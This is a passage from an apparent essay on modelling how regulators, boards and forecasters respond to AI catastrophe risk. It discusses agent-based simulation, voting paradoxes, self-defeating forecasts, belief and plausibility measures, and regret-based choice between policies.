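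Now suppose safety research halves the chance of an accident under both laws. The average chance falls by about 40%, to 7.8%, because there are fewer accidents to prompt a strict law and the law is now lax in 71% of years. A modeller who treated the law as fixed would have expected a 50% reduction.

This example needs few numbers because it assumes that legislators always react in the same way. If they learn from experience or grow tired of false alarms, the modeller needs new tables for later years. The periods must also be short enough to capture the fastest reactions. Attackers and defenders can respond to each other within hours, and a year of hourly periods would need 8,760 copies of each variable. Decision nodes make the model larger still because agents are assumed to forget nothing. After ten years of seeing whether an accident happened, a regulator could have any of 1,024 histories,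 and its policy must specify an action for each. The modeller could shorten the history to, for example, the number of accidents in the past three years.

In agent-based simulation, the modeller writes a rule for each company, regulator or attacker instead of using the network, lets these agents interact step by step, and runs the program many times to see how often each outcome occurs. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an example from climate policy by Robalino and Lempert, in which simulated energy users choose technologies, their choices affect the economy, and the economy affects their later choices. There were too many plausible combinations of input values to test them all, so Robalino and Lempert used 1,611 to represent the rest. A simulation can produce races or waves of regulation that nobody wrote into it, but each rule is an assumption about behaviour, and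 with many rules it can be hard to tell which ones caused the result.

An alternative that takes less work is to keep the model static and update it often. Participants in the workshop generally wanted updates to follow important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, and not just a fixed schedule. They also wanted modellers to record the assumptions behind each parameter, so that they could see which assumptions a new event calls into question. But they worried that the field has too few resources to keep up.

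### Assumed rationality

A utility node gives an institution one consistent set of goals, but the people who run it may want different things. In Mogensen and Thorstad's example, 60% of voters prefer a mixture of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40% prefer a tax alone. The mixture wins in a vote between the two, but if the ballot offers two versions of the mixture and its supporters split evenly between them, the tax wins with 40% of the vote.

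The same could happen on a company's board. Suppose six of ten directors want to delay a model's release and four want to go ahead. If the options are to release now, wait a month or wait six months, the six may split evenly between the two delays, and the company releases the model with four votes. A utility node that ranks either delay above release can't reproduce this result.

To predict the decision, the modeller has to know the voting rule and who chooses the options. If directors could vote for every option they found acceptable, a delay would probably win. The modeller could give each director a decision node and add a node for the vote, but would then have to estimate ten sets of goals.

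A modeller can also easily make a utility node fit past behaviour. Suppose a company withholds a model with a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe and later releases one with a 6% chance. No single benefit-to-loss ratio explains both decisions, but the modeller can assume that the later model was more profitable. That may be true, or the company may have a new chief executive. Without separate evidence about profits, the assumption fits the past decisions but doesn't help predict the next one.

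Noisy utility maximisation allows for mistakes but treats them as random. A board that consistently underestimates danger will make most of its mistakes in the same direction, so the modeller also needs to represent what the board believes.

### No outcomes to check against

Analysts have no record of AI catastrophes to check their models against, as they do for floods. Jackson and colleagues point out that waiting for such a record would defeat the purpose of the models. Even in the nuclear simulator studies, where researchers could observe the outcomes, analysts using the same method sometimes disagreed.

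Detail can make an estimate look more accurate than it is. If a modeller divides a response into eight factors and overestimates the probability of each by 20%, the product is 4.3 times the correct value. Independent errors would partly cancel, but errors about the same institution often have a common cause. Workshop participants doubted that the available data justify very detailed models, and thought simpler ones might give more stable results.

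Modellers can still test parts of a model. A randomised trial can measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers. A company could run a similar trial to see how often its staff act on a planted warning, though this wouldn't show what the board would do with billions of dollars at stake. Modellers can also vary one input at a time. If the result hardly changes, an error in that input matters less, although the model may still be wrong for other reasons.

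The workshop also found no consensus on which type of model suits which AI risk. The options include fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks and influence diagrams. Participants increasingly agreed that the field should use several models side by side. A model used to check whether risk has crossed a limit needs a clear definition of that limit, while one used to compare safeguards has to represent how each safeguard works. The same policy can also come out best in models with different assumptions, even if their estimates of the size of the risk differ.

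The developer example shows this kind of agreement. With the conditional response node, the risk is 0.8% if a regulator orders the developer to withhold flagged models and 1.1% with the better test. In the adversarial risk analysis, the figures are 0.72% and 0.75%. The order gives the lower risk in both models, though by much less in the second. This agreement is only modest evidence for the order, because both models use the same figures for the test and the danger.

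Jackson and colleagues also suggest averaging several models, as weather forecasters do. Forecasters can give more weight to models that have predicted well in the past, but for AI catastrophes the weights would have to come from judgement.

### Forecasts that change the response

Publishing a forecast of what an institution will do can change what it does. Suppose the risk of a serious accident is 40% if the published forecast is zero, and falls by 0.6 percentage points for every point the forecast rises, because the government responds with more precautions. A forecaster who ignores this effect and publishes 40% will be wrong, because the risk will fall to 16%. A forecast of 25% would be right, since it would reduce the risk by 15 points, to 25%.

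In general, a forecast p is consistent if

f(p) = p

where f(p) is the true probability once p is public. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, argued that such forecasts can exist even though people react to them. The key condition is that the reaction has no sudden jumps. If we plot the true probability against the published one, both from 0% to 100%, an unbroken line across the graph must meet the diagonal where the two are equal. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, notes that at least one correct prediction exists in most self-defeating cases. There may be several if a forecast encourages what it predicts, just as a game can have several equilibria.

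A sudden reaction to a forecast can make a consistent forecast impossible, as in the earlier example of the consultant whose every report was wrong. The same happens if the government bans releases whenever the published risk is at least 20%, and a ban reduces the risk from 40% to 5%.

If the forecaster doesn't know exactly where the government's limit is, a consistent forecast may exist again. Suppose the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 15% and 25%. A forecast of 20.6% then gives a 56% chance of a ban and an overall risk of 20.6%.

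Economists have found less encouraging results in more complicated settings. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public prediction unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* concludes, more optimistically, that accurate prediction is possible no matter how predictions affect events.

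Whether forecasts count as accurate can depend on whether they are judged one at a time or on average. In the example with a known limit of 20%, a forecaster could publish 20% on 57% of occasions and 19.9% on the rest. Each forecast would be wrong for its own occasion, but accidents would happen about 20% of the time overall, close to the average forecast.

Accurate forecasts are also often undesirable, according to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. In the example with gradual precautions, the correct forecast is 25%, but an incorrect forecast of 40% would reduce the risk to 16%. A forecaster who wants to prevent accidents may be tempted to exaggerate, but a government that noticed would start to discount the warnings.

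*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional predictions instead, and suggests they might clear up some of the confusion over why estimates of AI risk vary so widely. In the ban example, the forecaster would publish two figures, as the consultant could: a 40% risk without a ban and a 5% risk with one. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, reach a similar view about climate change. They consider prediction "largely intractable" when behaviour responds to information, and see promise in combining conditional probabilities with scenarios.

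### Measuring ignorance separately

Some analysts would avoid giving a single probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that one number hides how much of our uncertainty is ignorance. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. If you assumed that the unseen sides had stars in the same proportion as the ones you had seen, you would put the probability at 1/3.

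Lohn asks experts to divide a total of 1 between certainty that an event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). Then

Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I, probability = C / (C + N)

An expert who knows little about a regulator might assign 0.2 to the regulator stopping a dangerous release, 0.1 to it failing, and 0.7 to ignorance. The probability that the regulator stops the release is then 67%, but the Belief is only 20% and the Plausibility is 90%. Someone who saw only the 67% might think the expert had much better evidence.

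The same method could change how we interpret disagreements. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptical and concerned groups put the probability of catastrophe at about 0.1% and 25% respectively. Lohn shows that both figures are compatible with a Belief in catastrophe of 0.05%. If both groups held that Belief, they would disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they don't know. Lohn doubts that this fully explains the gap, because the groups' written arguments suggest that their Beliefs differ too.

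Combining experts' answers is harder. Suppose one expert assigns 15% to a catastrophe and 85% to no catastrophe, while another assigns 20% and 80%. Dempster's rule, a standard method, gives a Belief and a Plausibility of 4.2% each. Yager's rule treats the conflict between the experts as ignorance, and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that this variation between rules is an important shortcoming.

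The method also needs two numbers where a probability table needs one, so the 256-entry table would need 512 numbers. A range of probabilities may also not settle what to do. For example, a developer with a benefit-to-loss ratio of 0.08 would release a model if its chance of causing a catastrophe were 3%, but withhold it if the chance were 32%.

### Policies that work in many scenarios

Robust decision making, developed by Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, starts from the available policies. Analysts treat each possible response by an institution as a scenario and look for a policy that works reasonably well across a wide range of them. They simulate each policy in many scenarios, find where it fails, then revise it and test it again. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that relying on predictions under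 such uncertainty can undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that regulators have the resources to act early, expand their actions if necessary and respond quickly to change. A modeller who tests such a policy still has to ask whether future regulators would use those powers.

Analysts often compare policies by their regret, meaning how much worse a policy does in a scenario than the best policy for that scenario. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses 100 structures for a model of the climate and economy. It finds the best policy for each structure and ranks these 100 policies by their largest regret, without giving any structure a probability. An AI risk modeller could do the same with several models of how a regulator behaves.

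A stricter rule is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate-economy models, warns that this rule is often too conservative.

| Project | Risk if the regulator acts | Risk if the regulator doesn't act |
|---|---|---|
| Alert system for the regulator | 1.0% | 5.2% |
| Safeguards inside companies | 4.0% | 5.0% |

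The safeguards have the better worst case, but they reduce the risk by only 0.2 points more than the alert system if the regulator doesn't act, and by 3 points less if it does. Their largest regret is 3 points, compared with 0.2 for the alert system, so a funder minimising the largest regret would choose the alert system.

One reply is that this choice still weighs the scenarios implicitly. The alert system has the lower expected risk only if the probability that the regulator acts is above 6.25%, so anyone who chooses it on those grounds is assuming that it is. But judging whether the probability is above 6.25% is much easier than estimating it precisely. A funder who thinks it could be anywhere from 20% to 80% can still choose.

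Other rules introduce weights by counting scenarios. An analyst might prefer the project that does best in the most scenarios. In the table, each project does best in one scenario, so they tie. If the analyst splits the regulator's failure to act into three scenarios (no legal power, no staff and no political support), the safeguards win by three to one, although nothing about the world has changed.

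Mogensen and Thorstad discuss this objection. They find it hard to deny that an analyst who counts scenarios is using probabilities, because counting treats the scenarios as equally likely and exactly one of them will turn out to be true. They see a possible answer if the analyst counts probability distributions instead. When the evidence is vague, there may be no single correct distribution, and then a count of distributions would not be a probability.

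Minimising the largest regret doesn't require counting, but the result can depend on which projects are on the list. Suppose the funder could also support a voluntary pact between companies. The risk with the pact is 1% if the regulator doesn't act and 8% if it does, because regulation would break up the pact. The largest regrets are now 4.2 points for the alert system, 4 for the safeguards and 7 for the pact, so the rule selects the safeguards instead of the alert system. A defender of the rule could say that the safeguards are a hedge, since their risk hardly depends on the regulator. But whatever the probability that the regulator acts, either the alert system or the pact has an expected risk at least one point lower than the safeguards.

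All these methods also depend on someone thinking of the right scenarios. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that the main difficulty in analysing AI catastrophes is that nobody can list all the possible ones. They propose regular rounds in which one group writes detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely and how costly each would be. The US government already asks insurers to estimate their losses from specific imaginary attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta.

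An AI scenario could be just as specific about the response, for example by stating which agency learns of the danger and how long it takes to order a shutdown. The underwriters could then estimate losses with and without that order. This approach uses probabilities again, but for events described precisely enough that two underwriters would know they were estimating the same thing.
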